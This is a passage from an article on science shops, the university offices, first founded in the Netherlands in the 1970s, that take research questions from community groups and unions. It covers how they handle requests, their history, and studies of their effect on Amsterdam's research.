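# Science shops and other university channels for research questions from civil society

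## What a science shop does with a question from the public

A science shop is an office, usually at a university, that takes research questions from civil society organisations, such as community groups, trade unions and patients' associations, and finds students or researchers to answer them free or at low cost. Dutch students and university staff opened the first ones in the early 1970s. The English name is a literal translation of the Dutch *wetenschapswinkel* and is slightly misleading, because *wetenschap* also covers the social sciences and the humanities. Science shops elsewhere have names such as Shopfront, Knowledge Co-op and Interchange.

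The usual definition comes from *How does a Science Shop work?* (2022), a guide by Living Knowledge, the international network of science shops. It says that a shop offers "independent, participatory research support in response to concerns experienced by civil society". The network explains that support must come without financial barriers, and that it is participatory because the people who bring a problem also bring knowledge about it. The work must also start from a concern, which excludes questions asked out of curiosity.

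The questions are mostly local and practical. Leydesdorff and Ward (2005), in *Science shops*, describe Danish undergraduates who tested a suburb's ponds because residents complained about the smell. The students then advised the municipality, which lacked the knowledge and money to deal with the problem. An Austrian organisation wanted to know whether volunteer companions helped mentally disabled people. Mulder (2025), in *Science shops*, reports that midwives and students at the University of Groningen worked out better ways to assess blood loss when a woman gives birth in a bath.

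Science shops try to fill a gap that sociologists call undone science. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) defines this as research that social movements or civil society organisations think worth doing but that others leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Frickel and colleagues argue that knowledge tends to follow the interests of privileged groups because elites set the priorities of public and private funders, and research has grown complex and expensive. They allow for exceptions, including projects that researchers can complete without outside funding. Student theses can be such projects because they cost little.

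### Who may ask

The organisation that brings the question is called the client group. *Bread, Cheese, and Expertise* (Farkas 2002), a doctoral thesis based on thirteen months of fieldwork in the Netherlands, found that most clients were non-profit bodies such as environmental groups, tenants' associations, childcare centres and organisations of elderly or disabled people, with an occasional municipality, farmer or start-up company. Shops may apply up to three criteria: the client cannot pay for the research, has no commercial aim, and can use the result. Shops have disagreed from early on about how strictly to apply these criteria.

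The rule about money reserves a scarce service for groups that would otherwise have no access to research. Mediators, the science shop employees who see a request through, apply it loosely. Living Knowledge's *Working with clients or civil society partners* describes a grey area in which they decide case by case whether a client can pay part of the cost or do part of the work. Some see a benefit in charging a little. Brigit Fokkinga, a former director of the shop at Nijmegen, told Farkas that people value free things less, and that contributing reminds clients that the problem is theirs.

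The ban on commercial aims comes with a condition that the results become public. Without these rules, a university would be giving free student labour to firms that could keep the benefit to themselves. Firms often have other offices to turn to. Advising them could also create conflicts of interest, since a shop that advised both a factory and its neighbours would eventually have to choose between them. This is one reason most Dutch universities keep separate units for companies and for civil society.

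The criterion that clients must be able to use the result assumes that they have some form of organisation, however informal. One person with a complaint can seldom use a report to change policy, but an association can take it to the council or the newspapers. Most shops therefore accept an individual as a client only if the research might matter to a wider group. The criterion also requires the shop's staff to deliver something the client can use.

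### One request, from letter to evaluation

Mulder, who works at Groningen, sets out the procedure in ten steps and adds that it is more circular in practice. In an invented example, the tenants' association of a 1960s block of flats writes to a science shop about black mould in the bedrooms. The landlord blames the tenants for keeping their windows shut, and the association wants to know whether the landlord is right.

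The first step is to obtain questions. This one arrived by letter, but mediators also solicit them. In the second step, the mediator meets the client to refine the question. Two members of the association's committee come to this intake meeting, and the mediator asks what they would do with an answer. They want the landlord to insulate the outer walls and are prepared to go to a tribunal over it. A researcher can't measure "Who is right?", so by the end of the meeting the question has become something like "With the ventilation from the flats' own vents, do the outer walls get cold enough for moisture to condense on them, whatever the tenants do with their windows?" According to the *Project mediation process* (2025) of Utrecht University's Science Shop for Biology, a table of project phases and the documents each produces, the client and the mediator already consider at this stage what form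 the results should take and who should hear of them.

The third step is a preliminary search through the literature and databases and among experts, and many requests go no further. If the municipality inspects damp homes for free, the mediator refers the association there. If an engineer has already surveyed the same type of building, a short letter of advice is enough. The question becomes a full project only if neither is the case. Farkas reports that the Nijmegen shop received 69 new inquiries in 2000, of which its staff answered 34 with advice and referred or turned away 11. The shop published nine reports that year. Some of those reports probably answered questions from earlier years, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate, but a full research project was clearly the less common outcome.

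Suppose that nobody has measured these walls. The mediator now needs a supervisor and a place in the curriculum (step four), and has to fit the question to them. The mediator may split the question, giving the measurements to a practical course in building physics and the landlord's legal duties to a law student. The question may also have to be expanded, because a master's thesis needs a theoretical component. The student might, for example, test a general model of condensation against readings from the flats. The main risk of the whole procedure is losing the original question. Bas de Boer, who headed the University of Amsterdam's science shop for nearly fifteen years, warned Farkas that this can happen when a project is made attractive to students. A student could earn a degree by improving the model without establishing whether these particular walls are too cold, which would not help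 the tenants. Supervisors approve the scientific quality of the work, but when the subject lies outside their own research they have little incentive to attend meetings or read drafts, and the mediator has few ways to make them do so.

The shop then looks for a student, or for a paid researcher and the money to pay one. Students usually work for course credit, though some shops have paid small stipends. The Nijmegen shop's flowchart allowed up to five months for this fifth step, and in 2000 six of its projects were waiting for someone to take them on. With waits like these, tenants who have a hearing in six weeks would do better to hire a surveyor. Living Knowledge reports that Danish clients could not be sure whether or when a student would choose their proposal, and some seem to have responded by bringing less urgent, longer-term problems.

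During step six, the research itself, the mediator keeps the parties in touch. For most projects this happens through a steering committee of the client, the student, the supervisor and the mediator, sometimes joined by outsiders such as an elected official. The committee meets several times to discuss progress and direction. A client who follows the work closely is more likely to end up satisfied, but close involvement can also slow the research. Farkas met a student at the University of Twente whose client, an organisation for undocumented women workers, asked for late changes to a questionnaire study. The changes meant long recalculations when the results were already at risk of becoming outdated.

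The shop's independence also comes under strain in the steering committee. Suppose the student finds that the walls are indeed too cold, but also that tenants in a third of the flats have taped over the vents. The association would rather not have the second finding published. Living Knowledge advises mediators to tell clients at the outset that the results will become public even if the clients dislike them. A client can normally negotiate a short embargo, long enough to prepare a response. The shop's independence also helps the association, since the report is useful at a tribunal largely because the association did not write it.

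The remaining steps deal with the findings. The student's thesis is of little use to a tenants' committee as it stands, so in step seven the mediator arranges a readable report, a public meeting or a press release. Step eight is help with using the result, which may include meetings with the landlord or legal proceedings. In step nine the mediator looks for follow-up work. If three other associations have written about mould, for example, the subject could become a research theme or a publication for the supervisor. Step ten is an evaluation with everyone involved. At the Utrecht shop this covers the process, content and usability of the work, and produces a report and a mark for the student. Nijmegen's flowchart included a further check after six months on what the client had done with the research. Wageningen University & Research tells applicants, in *What happens after you have submitted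 your research question?*, to expect a project to take about a year.

### Three functions and two forms

*Science Shops in Europe*, by Fischer, Leydesdorff and Schophaus, distinguishes three functions of science shops: service to clients, teaching, and influence on university research. All shops serve clients, and university-based shops can also perform the other two functions. The mould project would have served the tenants and given a student a thesis. It would also have influenced university research if the building physics group had then made damp housing part of its research programme. Fischer and colleagues found that most shops were mainly service-oriented, and that many university-based shops also relied heavily on teaching. The shops themselves regarded their influence on the research agenda as secondary. Fischer and colleagues knew of only one university, Tilburg, whose board systematically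 used science shop questions in planning research.

Teaching is so important to science shops because it covers the cost of the research. A professor who supervises the mould thesis is meeting a teaching obligation, and the student would have had to write a thesis anyway, so the university's extra cost is mainly the mediator's salary. However, Living Knowledge's *Organisational forms* acknowledges that such projects take somewhat more work to organise than textbook cases, which becomes a problem when budgets shrink.

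Dutch shops took two forms. A centralised shop is one office for the whole university, usually within its administration, while decentralised shops are separate offices inside single faculties or departments. Outsiders know where to go when there is a central office, but academics may come to see it as part of the bureaucracy. A faculty office is close to students and supervisors, but the public has to know whether a question belongs to, say, chemistry or physics. De Boer argued strongly for the centralised form. He told Farkas that clients tend to arrive with a fixed idea of the discipline they need, and that experts do not necessarily ask whether their own discipline is the best one for the problem. In the tenants' case, a physics shop would measure the walls, but a central mediator might notice that a lawyer could get them repaired sooner.

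Advocates of decentralised shops replied that these shops were closer to the client and would work more fully with citizens. Farkas found that both kinds of shop followed much the same procedure and that centralised shops often arranged research in a single discipline, so neither side's predictions were very accurate. The clearest difference may be that faculty-based coordinators more often help supervise the content of the research. Some shops work outside universities, which frees them from university rules but makes them more vulnerable when a subsidy ends.

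### Neighbouring kinds of research

A company that wants research from a university normally goes to a transfer office, which links researchers with firms and sells or licenses their work. Living Knowledge describes science shops as handling non-commercial contract research. In both cases, an outsider poses the question and somebody else does the research. The two differ in who pays, and a science shop's client cannot bargain to keep the results secret, as a paying company often can.

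A science shop takes its question from the public and leaves the data to researchers. The best-known form of citizen science does almost the reverse. In NestWatch, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, scientists design the study, and volunteers across North America monitor birds' nests and send in their records. Shirk, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Public Participation in Scientific Research*, sort projects by how much of the research process the public takes part in, and call the science shop model "contractual".

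In participatory research proper, the community also takes part in the analysis. After residents along Shermans Creek in Pennsylvania defeated a plan for a power plant, they wanted data on the stream's health before the next proposal came. They designed a monitoring programme with scientists' help, collected samples for three years and analysed the results in a workshop, where their knowledge of the watershed helped identify the likely causes of pollution. By comparison, the science shop model can look old-fashioned. Shirk and colleagues object that it can reinforce the division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that consumes it, although they grant that this public has more control than usual over the research agenda. They also caution against assuming that every community wants more control over research or would benefit from it. For example, a tenants' committee that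 meets on weekday evenings may be glad to have someone else take the humidity readings.

In *What do we do at the Science Shop?*, Wageningen University & Research (WUR) describes its science shop's work as community-based participatory research, in which people outside the university help to design the study as well as raise the question. A researcher drafts the action plan, the applicant must approve it, and advisers with different interests in the problem join before the research begins.

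## How Dutch students and staff founded the science shops, 1970 to 1990

The science shops began at universities that had grown very fast. Rip and Boeker (1975), in *Scientists and Social Responsibility in the Netherlands*, report that Dutch student numbers grew by nine per cent a year between 1955 and 1970, more than tripling over the period. Industry wanted graduates with technical skills, and the government paid for the expansion. According to Farkas, a growing share of the new students came from middle-class or working-class families, and many students disliked the consumer society that had come with new prosperity. A degree took seven years on average, which gave them time to act on their discontent.

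In 1963 students founded their own trade union, which campaigned for better grants and a say in running the universities. By the end of the decade student protests could draw thousands of people, over causes such as Vietnam, nuclear disarmament and housing. Students also complained that the universities worked for capital and did not care who else could use the knowledge they produced. In the late spring of 1969 students occupied university buildings and called for more democratic administration.

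In the science departments they also wanted the curriculum to include the social, ethical and philosophical sides of science. Almost all universities allowed experimental courses on these subjects, mainly to calm things down, according to Rip and Boeker, who both taught such courses. The legal basis for the courses was a clause in the Higher Education Act of 1960 that required universities to pay attention to "the advancement of a sense of social responsibility". Socialist members of parliament had added the clause by amendment. Conservatives thought it superfluous but let it pass, and only the Communists voted against it, because they expected the universities to teach the views of the ruling classes. The clause changed nothing for most of a decade, but after 1969 it was useful to anyone who had to justify a new course.

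Activists in the natural sciences later formed groups with names like Chemistry and Society or Physics and Society. Bas de Boer, who later ran the University of Amsterdam's science shop, remembered biotechnology as one of the main topics of the courses. Some people expected it to solve the world's food problems. De Boer saw this as a political question about resources, and thought society might not want to leave such decisions to researchers who assumed all would go well.

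The occupations also changed who governed the universities. From 1972 a new law gave each university an elected council of senior and junior academic staff, students, and administrative and technical staff. Similar councils in the departments set research policy and approved budgets. Rip and Boeker noted after two years that the councils had not yet developed a new policy on the responsibilities of scientists, though some had taken political decisions, such as offering scientific support to North Vietnam and turning down NATO grants. Rip and Boeker expected students and junior staff to take up outside causes more readily than professors because they had fewer interests of their own to protect. Farkas credits the students' new influence with steering money towards the science shops.

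### A box of cards and a bicycle shed

In March 1970 five students and two members of staff in the chemistry department at Utrecht proposed building socially useful work into the chemistry curriculum. It took them three years to get the university's approval for a working group. The group started its own newspaper and debated Vietnam and the consequences of giving scientific information to the Suharto regime in Indonesia. It later became the Utrecht Chemistry Science Shop.

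Jan Weerdenburg, who later co-edited two books on science shops, told Farkas that the University of Amsterdam's shop began as a cardboard box full of cards, each with the name of an activist group and its questions. The volunteers took the box along when they went to ask scientists for help, and carried it to an empty room when they wanted to work. Weerdenburg had started a biology degree at Utrecht in 1970 and liked the courses on science and society, but found them too theoretical. "I wanted to change society," he said, and he went to Amsterdam to join the group there. The chemistry shop at Groningen started in a bicycle shed.

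Accounts differ on which shop came first. In *Dutch Science Shops*, Farkas (1999) named the Amsterdam box, but in her thesis three years later she reported only that the accounts conflict. Fischer and colleagues name the chemistry shop at Utrecht and date it to 1973, when the working group there won its approval. One of the three, Loet Leydesdorff, helped found the chemistry shop in Amsterdam, so his support for Utrecht's claim carries some weight. *From science and society to society in science through the ISSNET network*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, more vaguely credits "a group of Dutch chemistry students".

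The question may have no good answer, because volunteers working with a box of cards would probably not have held a formal opening. The founding date of the university-wide shop in Amsterdam is also unclear. Fischer and colleagues date it to 1978, but a minister officially opened it in 1979, and its activities went back to about 1970. For Groningen, EU-Citizen.Science (2025), a European platform for citizen science, gives 1979, but by Farkas's account a work group had been setting up shops there since 1976, and the fifth dates from 1979.

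Weerdenburg called most founders' view of science positivistic. They had nothing against science itself, which they saw as an instrument that could give power to people who had little, and they wanted a say in which questions scientists studied. More radical students in the Critical University movement thought nothing would change until the university's whole governing structure was replaced. The shops were more modest, which probably made them easier for universities to accept. Farkas adds that starting in the natural sciences helped, because a group of mostly male chemists and physicists had some standing to argue for changing science. According to Living Knowledge's *History of Science Shops*, every Dutch university had a shop within ten years.

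### Trip and Pais

National politics also helped the science shops. A left-wing coalition took office in 1973 under the motto of an equal distribution of "income, wealth, and knowledge". Fischer and colleagues report that Fokele Trip, the country's first minister for science policy, actively promoted the "democratization of science" and welcomed proposals like the science shops. His 1974 policy memorandum set out a plan for research to follow social priorities. Rip and Boeker, who read it when it was new, saw it mainly as an attempt to coordinate government-financed institutes and bring their work closer to the government's own goals. Trip's idea of social priorities therefore gave the state a large say in what they were. But he also thought that scientists should not set the agenda alone, so he had reason to favour science shops, which collected questions from tenants and trade unions.

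The support wavered but outlasted the coalition. In 1977 the University of Amsterdam accepted the plan for a university-wide shop, and the trade unions had to defend it when the government tried to refuse a budget of 30,000 guilders. In 1979 Arie Pais, the minister of education and science in the centre-right cabinet that succeeded the coalition, opened the shop. That year he also wrote to the boards of all Dutch universities that the science shops served groups with limited access to university knowledge, and he urged the boards to make sure that these groups were not forgotten. Farkas thinks that such backing gave the existing shops credibility and helped new ones to open.

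### Marching with the client or finding a researcher

By the early 1980s, members of the shops were arguing about what a scientist owed to a client group. The disagreement was roughly between decentralised and centralised shops. Members of the decentralised shops mostly did the research themselves in the early years. Advocates of these shops thought that a chemist who had measured pollution for a group could also write letters on its behalf, join its demonstrations and go with it to meet local officials. A drawing from the physics shop at Utrecht shows a scientist at a protest, holding up a report titled "Measurements" in front of a sign for "The Action Model".

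The advocates wanted to bring scientists closer to clients, and also to change their own disciplines by changing what it was like to be a scientist.

Those who preferred one office for the whole university wanted it to remain a mediator that matched clients with researchers. De Boer, their most outspoken advocate, also argued that an office that saw requests from all over a region could serve as what he called an early warning system, telling researchers which social problems were coming. The Nijmegen shop once arranged a study of how people connect their illnesses with their environment, and José Dobbelsteen of that shop told Farkas that the topic had become perfectly normal seven years later. Staying out of the research also helped the mediators when an opponent called a report biased, because they could answer that they had only found the student and that a professor vouched for the quality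 of the work.

Such an office may also have suited clients, because it had a clear role: it took in questions and sent back answers. In 1973 trade union leaders had turned down an offer of help from a league of left-wing scientists, because they feared interference from intellectuals whose role in the union nobody had defined.

Part of the dispute was about method. Tony Hak's article "Action research is not science", published in a Dutch journal in 1981, described action research as taking the workers' side against the company's managers, for instance by looking for arguments against shift work where a company would study how to extend it. In Hak's account, the researcher treated the people in the study as partners, wrote up the results as a campaign brochure and worked from a Marxist theory of science. Others in the movement agreed with him that this was not science. Their worry was sensible,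 because a client who wants to convince a council needs a report that the council cannot dismiss as a pamphlet.

A different criticism applied to both camps. R. Hooghiemstra and M. van der Luit wrote in 1982 that the shops strengthened the power of experts over client groups, because "a counter-expert is still an expert". A counter-expert is a specialist who checks or contests the findings of the other side's specialists. Residents who find one may win their case, but they rely on somebody else's knowledge and will need an expert again next time. The group at Wageningen found the existing shops technocratic and, by Farkas's account, became a science shop itself to criticise them more effectively.

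The objection fairly describes what most shops did, but its implications are less clear. Many clients had no wish to become researchers. They wanted a municipality or a company to take them seriously, and an expert's name on the report often achieved this. The founders had set out to make expertise available to weaker groups, and on the whole they did. The shops left open the separate question of whether these groups would then depend on it less.

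In practice the two models overlapped. Nijmegen had a centralised shop, but Hooghiemstra and van der Luit classed it as participatory because the client sat in the group that guided each project. The argument died down in the later 1980s, when universities began to cut budgets and the shops had to defend themselves together.

### Whose questions to take

Leydesdorff remembered that in the early days all sorts of people knocked on his door. One man from the edge of Amsterdam had trouble with his sundial. Leydesdorff took him to a professor of astronomy, who was delighted, and all three went to the man's house, where the professor fixed the sundial. The number of requests, small at first, then grew. A women's group wanted to know about the air in its building, and neighbourhood associations asked about polluted soil. Soon about forty questions were waiting, and the shop was debating with the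 university council which kinds it should answer.

The three criteria for clients came out of debates like this one. As Farkas states it, the criterion about using the result required the client to be able to make a concrete change in policy. The chemistry shop at Utrecht went much further. For a time it required clients to use the results "to organize people in their fight for a socialist society". Others in the movement objected that this asked too much of potential clients. Their objection seems reasonable, since a housing association would have had to take up a political programme to get the damp in its walls measured.

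Elsewhere, politics influenced the choice of questions less openly. Angela van Aalst, who was a secretary at the Nijmegen shop for fifteen years, told Farkas that when a group with a different worldview sent in a question, the staff could always find a criterion to justify turning it down. She thought this was sometimes manipulation. By the late 1990s, Nijmegen had an explicit rule that results must not add to inequality in society, which excluded racist groups and the far right.

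Some shops also had standards for researchers. In its early years, the Nijmegen shop might match a women's organisation that had a question about divorce with a student whose parents were divorced, because it regarded personal experience as a qualification. Van Aalst had seen this attitude reverse, so that emotional involvement could be grounds for refusing a student. These standards never became as uniform as those for clients, and they mattered less once the shops had trouble finding any students.

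Early on, many science shops refused questions from well-financed groups because they feared ending up in the service of capital. They relaxed this rule for several reasons. By the end of the 1980s, many of their old clients had money. Environmental organisations and trade unions had become professional, and some employed their own experts. Shops that kept the rule would have lost a whole class of interesting questions. Some companies also made things the movement approved of, such as biodegradable products or aids for disabled people. De Boer's shop in Amsterdam declined purely commercial questions but would consider those from a company that really meant to solve a social problem.

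In 1997 Dick Schlüter, the coordinator at the University of Twente, which called itself the "Enterprising University", wrote a list of criteria for small and medium-sized companies. He gave weight to a product's environmental merits and to the jobs it might bring to the region. He also considered the firm's profit margin and number of employees, and preferred firms at an early stage of development. If a company wanted secrecy, the shop could write one report for the company and another for the press, or withhold the full report for a year or two. Schlüter thought this a minor problem. It seems more serious given the old condition that all results be public, because a two-year delay gives a firm much of the benefit of secrecy. Few other shops adopted Twente's list, although by 2002 most of them took questions from companies.

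### Latent social demand

The founders' plan assumed that society was full of research questions and that the people who had them only lacked a place to ask. Writers on science shops call this latent social demand. If the assumption was right, a shop needed little more than a box of cards and somebody to write the questions down and carry them to the right laboratory.

After the academic year 1977–78, the staff of the Amsterdam science shop concluded that trade unions nearly always brought one-off technical problems. The unions needed a service, and their requests seldom had an obvious scientific problem behind them. The staff therefore stopped waiting for suitable requests and began to look for workplace situations that might contain a scientific problem. Farkas found the same pattern at other shops twenty years later. Some clients arrived with a specific question, and a few with a written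 research question, but others had only a general problem. Sometimes a mediator who had followed local events wrote a question first and then looked for a client willing to sponsor it.

A 1999 case that Farkas followed closely shows how much a problem can differ from a research question. Residents of the Gagels neighbourhood in Steenwijk had been in conflict with two carpet companies and the local authorities for eight years. They were worried about cancer, a smell and the water, and wanted all three dealt with. They also distrusted the existing studies. Henk Mulder of the Groningen chemistry shop let them tell the whole story at the first meeting. At the second, he proposed starting with the smell, because two reports with data on it already existed, while a proper study of cancer rates could take years. A student combined the figures from both companies in a computer model and calculated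 the worst case. One company turned out to be over the legal limit for odour.

At the meeting that followed in the town hall, the residents expected Mulder to prove everything they had claimed. Instead, he said that toxic emissions were not currently a problem, although nobody had data from more than ten years back. Everyone was relieved, including the residents. The residents, companies and authorities then together hired an independent firm to take new measurements. Nobody had originally asked the question that Mulder's student answered. When tempers rose, the residents signalled to each other to let Mulder do the talking, which is much the sort of dependence that Hooghiemstra and van der Luit had complained about.

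The assumption's second weakness was that much of the work residents needed was routine. A family on polluted ground needs its soil tested, and the next family needs the same test. The first sample may interest a chemist, but the twentieth analysis by the same standard method teaches the chemist nothing and will not lead to a publication. Scientists tired of such work while residents still needed it. Hajo Broersma, a mathematician who helped to run the Twente shop, said that his colleagues had "little time for scientific problems that do not lead to publication".

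The chemistry shop in Groningen had no laboratory, so it worked mostly with data that consultants, factories and public agencies had already collected. Students at the chemistry shop in Eindhoven tested soil, but they were not certified, so clients could not use the results in legal proceedings. A student there explained that people could at least learn from the test whether it was worth paying a certified firm. This was useful to households with little money, but it fell short of the founders' hope of changing what universities study.

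Broersma also advised against advertising for questions, on the grounds that any relevant question "would have already been asked". This was a strong form of the belief in latent demand, and the shops could not act on it. They had to look for questions, and those they found did not always fit. In 2001 Jo Haesen, a mediator at Maastricht, told Farkas that a project for a neighbourhood association opposed to a new shopping mall was "a very typical science shop project", but that only half of the shop's projects were typical.

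### From volunteers to mediators

Turning problems into research questions took time and skill, and volunteers were not well placed to do it. They chose projects by personal interest or by how much free time they had. At Nijmegen they worked in five theme groups: nuclear energy, housing, women, anti-militarism, and labour, which the group called "working and not-working". No one chaired the meetings, so that no one would have more power than the rest. Representatives of the theme groups had to discuss everything with their members before taking a position. "So much meeting time!" van Aalst recalled. She also showed Farkas the shop's annual report for 1974, which described a piece of research with great care but left out what came of it for the client.

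Universities gave the shops a small budget and, some years later, paid for staff, often a secretary first and a coordinator soon after. The volunteers at Nijmegen tried to keep an equal say even after staff were hired. Much of the extra labour in the 1980s came from conscientious objectors, young men who refused military service and did civilian work instead. Those with scientific training could choose a science shop. They gave the shops steady, skilled help while the universities were changing, and they wrote many of the proposals that brought in money for permanent posts. The government's main condition was that nobody should use such a job to build a career, but this did not always hold. Mulder, for example, came to the Groningen chemistry shop as a conscientious objector in 1989 and stayed.

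The volunteers had often belonged to the movements that the shop served and brought questions with them, while a conscientious objector on the new staff might know nobody in the local tenants' association. Outreach therefore became part of the job. Mediators gave talks to community groups, rang journalists when a project ended, and published annual reports that counted the questions received, referred and refused. The counts were partly for the university administration, which wanted evidence that the shop was worth its budget.

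Professional shops also needed contact with one another, so in the early 1980s they set up a national forum. For some years, they continued their internal quarrels there. More women were becoming coordinators, and several of them were frustrated with the forum. They felt that men liked to design organisations and leave the daily work to others, and they feared that the job would lose status as women took it over, as had happened in other occupations. They formed their own group to address these concerns and to collaborate on research about women's emancipation. The group later stopped meeting.

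The largest change was that mediators increasingly gave questions to students as thesis projects, whereas the early volunteers had answered many themselves. The professor who supervised the thesis checked the science, which left the mediator free to deal with the client. The shops could also take on more work, because a student no longer had to care about the client's cause to do a good project. Jan van Diepen, a conscientious objector at Twente, said that the supervisors raised the quality of the reports "while we became intermediaries".

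Shorter degrees and reduced student support also pushed the shops toward thesis research. The government had proposed cutting degrees to four or five years as early as 1971, but resistance from the universities delayed the cuts until the 1980s and 1990s. Students who had once had up to seven years of state support now had to finish in four or five, which left little time for unpaid work. Universities also began to ask what the shops contributed to teaching. Thesis research addressed both problems because it counted toward the student's degree and the shop could report it as education. However, the shops now had to find questions that would both attract students and satisfy examiners, unlike requests for another soil test.

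### The institutes outside the universities

Two organisations of scientists tried to do similar work outside the universities. The older one, founded in 1946, had mainly held discussions about the responsibilities of science. Former student activists had founded the other in 1969 as a trade union for scientists, with the long-term aim of fighting capitalism. From about 1974 the two lobbied together for public money, and in 1978 a national foundation opened four experimental Institutes for Socially Oriented Research (IMGOs, from the Dutch initials). The ministry's science policy directorate paid for them.

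The IMGOs promised clients a say in both steering and carrying out the research, which was more than most science shops offered. One advocate wrote that the client was less a king than a partner in discussion. The institutes also set themselves apart from the shops by specialising in health and safety at work, agriculture, regional energy and environment, and mental health. In practice, the two networks used similar methods and sometimes shared projects. The government did not want to fund the IMGOs indefinitely, and they eventually closed or merged with science shops. Farkas attributes this to the lack of long-term funding and to their independence from the universities. Without thesis students and salaried supervisors, an independent institute had to find money for its researchers every year.

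## What ten years of questions changed in Amsterdam's research

According to Fischer and colleagues, the University of Amsterdam wanted its science shop to help develop the university's science policy in discussion with outside organisations, as well as answer client groups. They report that a representative of the trade union federation attended meetings of the shop's daily board. Leydesdorff and Ward contrast this with the group in Utrecht, which preferred to stay in opposition. Amsterdam was therefore a good place to study whether questions from the public could change a university's research, and its shop was the first where researchers looked for such a change.

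Outside groups formally had a strong position in the Amsterdam shop. Meertens and Nieman (1979), in *The Amsterdam Science Shop*, describe a general board that had the final say within the shop, with twelve representatives of progressive groups and twelve of the university. The shop also advised the university's own board on how to organise socially relevant research. National policy had offered outside groups much less. Smit (2021), in *Utility spots*, a history of the places where Dutch scientists met the users of their work, notes that Trip's plans of 1974 gave unions, activist groups and consumer associations no part in setting research priorities.

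Giving client representatives seats on the board achieved less than the founders had hoped. Most of the general political discussions were about the university's internal politics. Some representatives enjoyed the fighting and others watched in astonishment, but none felt able to take part. They had more to say about how to organise research on noise or youth unemployment. The shop also asked the unions about their science policy and learned that only the national federations had one. A member of the unions' science policy group suggested that scientists should take responsibility for such decisions themselves.

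### Who asked, and for what

Amsterdam's central shop received 2,285 questions between 1976 and 1985, according to Farkas. Labour groups asked 495 of them, a little over a fifth. Environmental groups and organisations working on development in the Third World also had some influence on the shop, though less than the unions. The organisers solicited some of the questions, so the total is an imperfect measure of what the public wanted to know. In March 1977, before the university had recognised the shop, they approached unions and environmental groups and drew up an inventory of possible research.

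Some questions needed much more research than others. A chocolate factory told its union that it would dismiss 60 workers, and the union wanted somebody to check the management's reasoning. An economist found that the factory's finances were not so bad and that the dismissals were unnecessary. The negotiations that followed revealed that the management had withheld vital information, and the workers left gradually and on better terms. The printers' union reported that members who worked with the letterflex process had skin and eye irritation. The university's chemists disagreed with the labour inspector and concluded that the chemicals were harmful. The inspector read their report and agreed, and working conditions changed.

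The shop advertised accepted questions in the university's weekly paper. If nobody replied, a member of its research committee approached staff and students in person. By about the autumn of 1978, the shop had received 326 questions and mediated 192 of them. Mediation depended on finding a willing member of staff. A lawyer for a group of women prisoners needed an expert on air conditioning for a case against the government, but no one at the university would help. Experts at another institute gave informal advice, and the court ordered an investigation of the prison's system. Questions about noise were difficult because the research on it took place elsewhere in the country, so students in Amsterdam could hardly study it.

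The shop received so many similar questions that it decided it needed its own research policy. It set up contact groups in the departments and began to sort the questions into areas such as industrial safety, energy, unemployment and housing. A department that would have ignored a single request might then adopt a whole area. Meertens and Nieman saw a risk in this, because research on a general subject tends to move away from the original questions and may no longer be useful to the people who asked them by the time it is finished.

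They also noticed that people in the movement judged success by two standards. The natural scientists mostly judged a project by whether it helped the client, while others, largely from the social sciences, saw the shop as a means of changing education and research. The letterflex project was plainly a success by the first standard, but it might not count as one by the second unless the chemists went on to study something they would otherwise have left alone.

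### How often a question led to more research

Between 1984 and 1986 Loet Leydesdorff, his colleague Peter van den Besselaar and a student, Rolf Zaal, ran a series of mainly quantitative studies that applied the second standard. Zaal's dissertation appeared in 1986, and he and Leydesdorff published an article on the shop's influence the following year. They reported that work for clients had led to follow-up research, publications and "many enduring effects on academic practice". According to Farkas's summary, researchers had developed new methods, gained access to data, found teaching material and continued their existing lines of research.

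About 14 per cent of the shop's reports became scientific publications. That seems respectable for work that often began as student research for a tenants' group or a union, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary student projects at the same university were published. A later search of journal databases for the term "science shop" found none of these publications, perhaps because they were in Dutch or did not mention the shop.

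Zaal found two circumstances that made follow-up research more likely, one of which was that the researcher personally cared about the client's social aims. But the shops increasingly relied on thesis students, and if Zaal was right, a project was less likely to lead to further research when the student had no interest in the client's cause.

Follow-up was also more likely when the researcher had reformulated the client's question. Clients tended to ask for a description or an inventory of their own case, and the researcher could turn this into a question that called for an explanation and applied elsewhere too. In the letterflex case, a chemist might have gone on from the printers' complaints to ask how a whole class of compounds damages the skin. The economist at the chocolate factory could not do the same, because there was nothing left to find out after checking the management's figures.

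One client asked the shop whether motor racing made spectators aggressive, because crowds overran the small town of Zandvoort every year during the Grand Prix. Criminologists decided that a full scientific report was impossible and unnecessary. They thought some research on the public and the local police, with a comparison of other towns that held such races, would be enough to draw conclusions about Zandvoort. Meertens and Nieman considered this typical of work with clients, in which researchers covered several sides of a problem roughly instead of studying one thoroughly, as they normally would, and stopped earlier. This was a sensible way to serve the town, but by Zaal's account such research was the least likely to lead to further research.

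The obstacles Zaal lists are that many questions had no substantial connection with departments' existing research programmes, that the research they required was very applied, and that researchers lacked time. He recommended that the shops spend longer on reformulating questions and that universities give more support to students who wanted to do practical research. Spending longer on reformulation risks losing the client's original question, a danger de Boer warned of.

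A study inside one university is fairly good evidence of how influence on research comes about, since the people who did or did not continue a project know the circumstances. It is weaker evidence of how much influence there was. Presumably only the researchers could report their concern for the client or their lack of time, and "no time" is an easy answer for someone who had no interest. Continuing an existing line of research is also a doubtful case of influence, because the line might well have continued without the client. Most of the researchers who took part had volunteered, so they were probably more open to such questions than their colleagues. Leydesdorff had also helped to set up the shop, although he and Zaal did not hide its difficulties.

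A comparison with similar departments at a university without a science shop would have helped, but such a university would have been hard to find in the Netherlands of the 1980s. Later researchers did not solve the problem either. *Science shops: a concept for community based learning* draws on interviews with staff of nine shops that had already reported an effect on teaching or research. Interviews with shops selected this way can show what kinds of effect occur but not how common they are.

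### What the unions could ask for

The obstacles Zaal described were all on the university's side. Leydesdorff and van den Besselaar, who worked with the unions through the shop, found others on the client's side. They wanted to know whether unions could turn their needs into programmes of scientific and technical research, as large companies did.

Many chemical plants, for example, need shift work because their processes are difficult to stop and start. A union can accept the process and bargain for higher pay or shorter hours, or it can call for research into processes that are easier to switch off. Only the call for research gives a chemical engineer something to study. Leydesdorff and van den Besselaar expected that unions left to themselves would bargain over pay and hours, and that scientists and union officials would need time to build a shared interest in the research.

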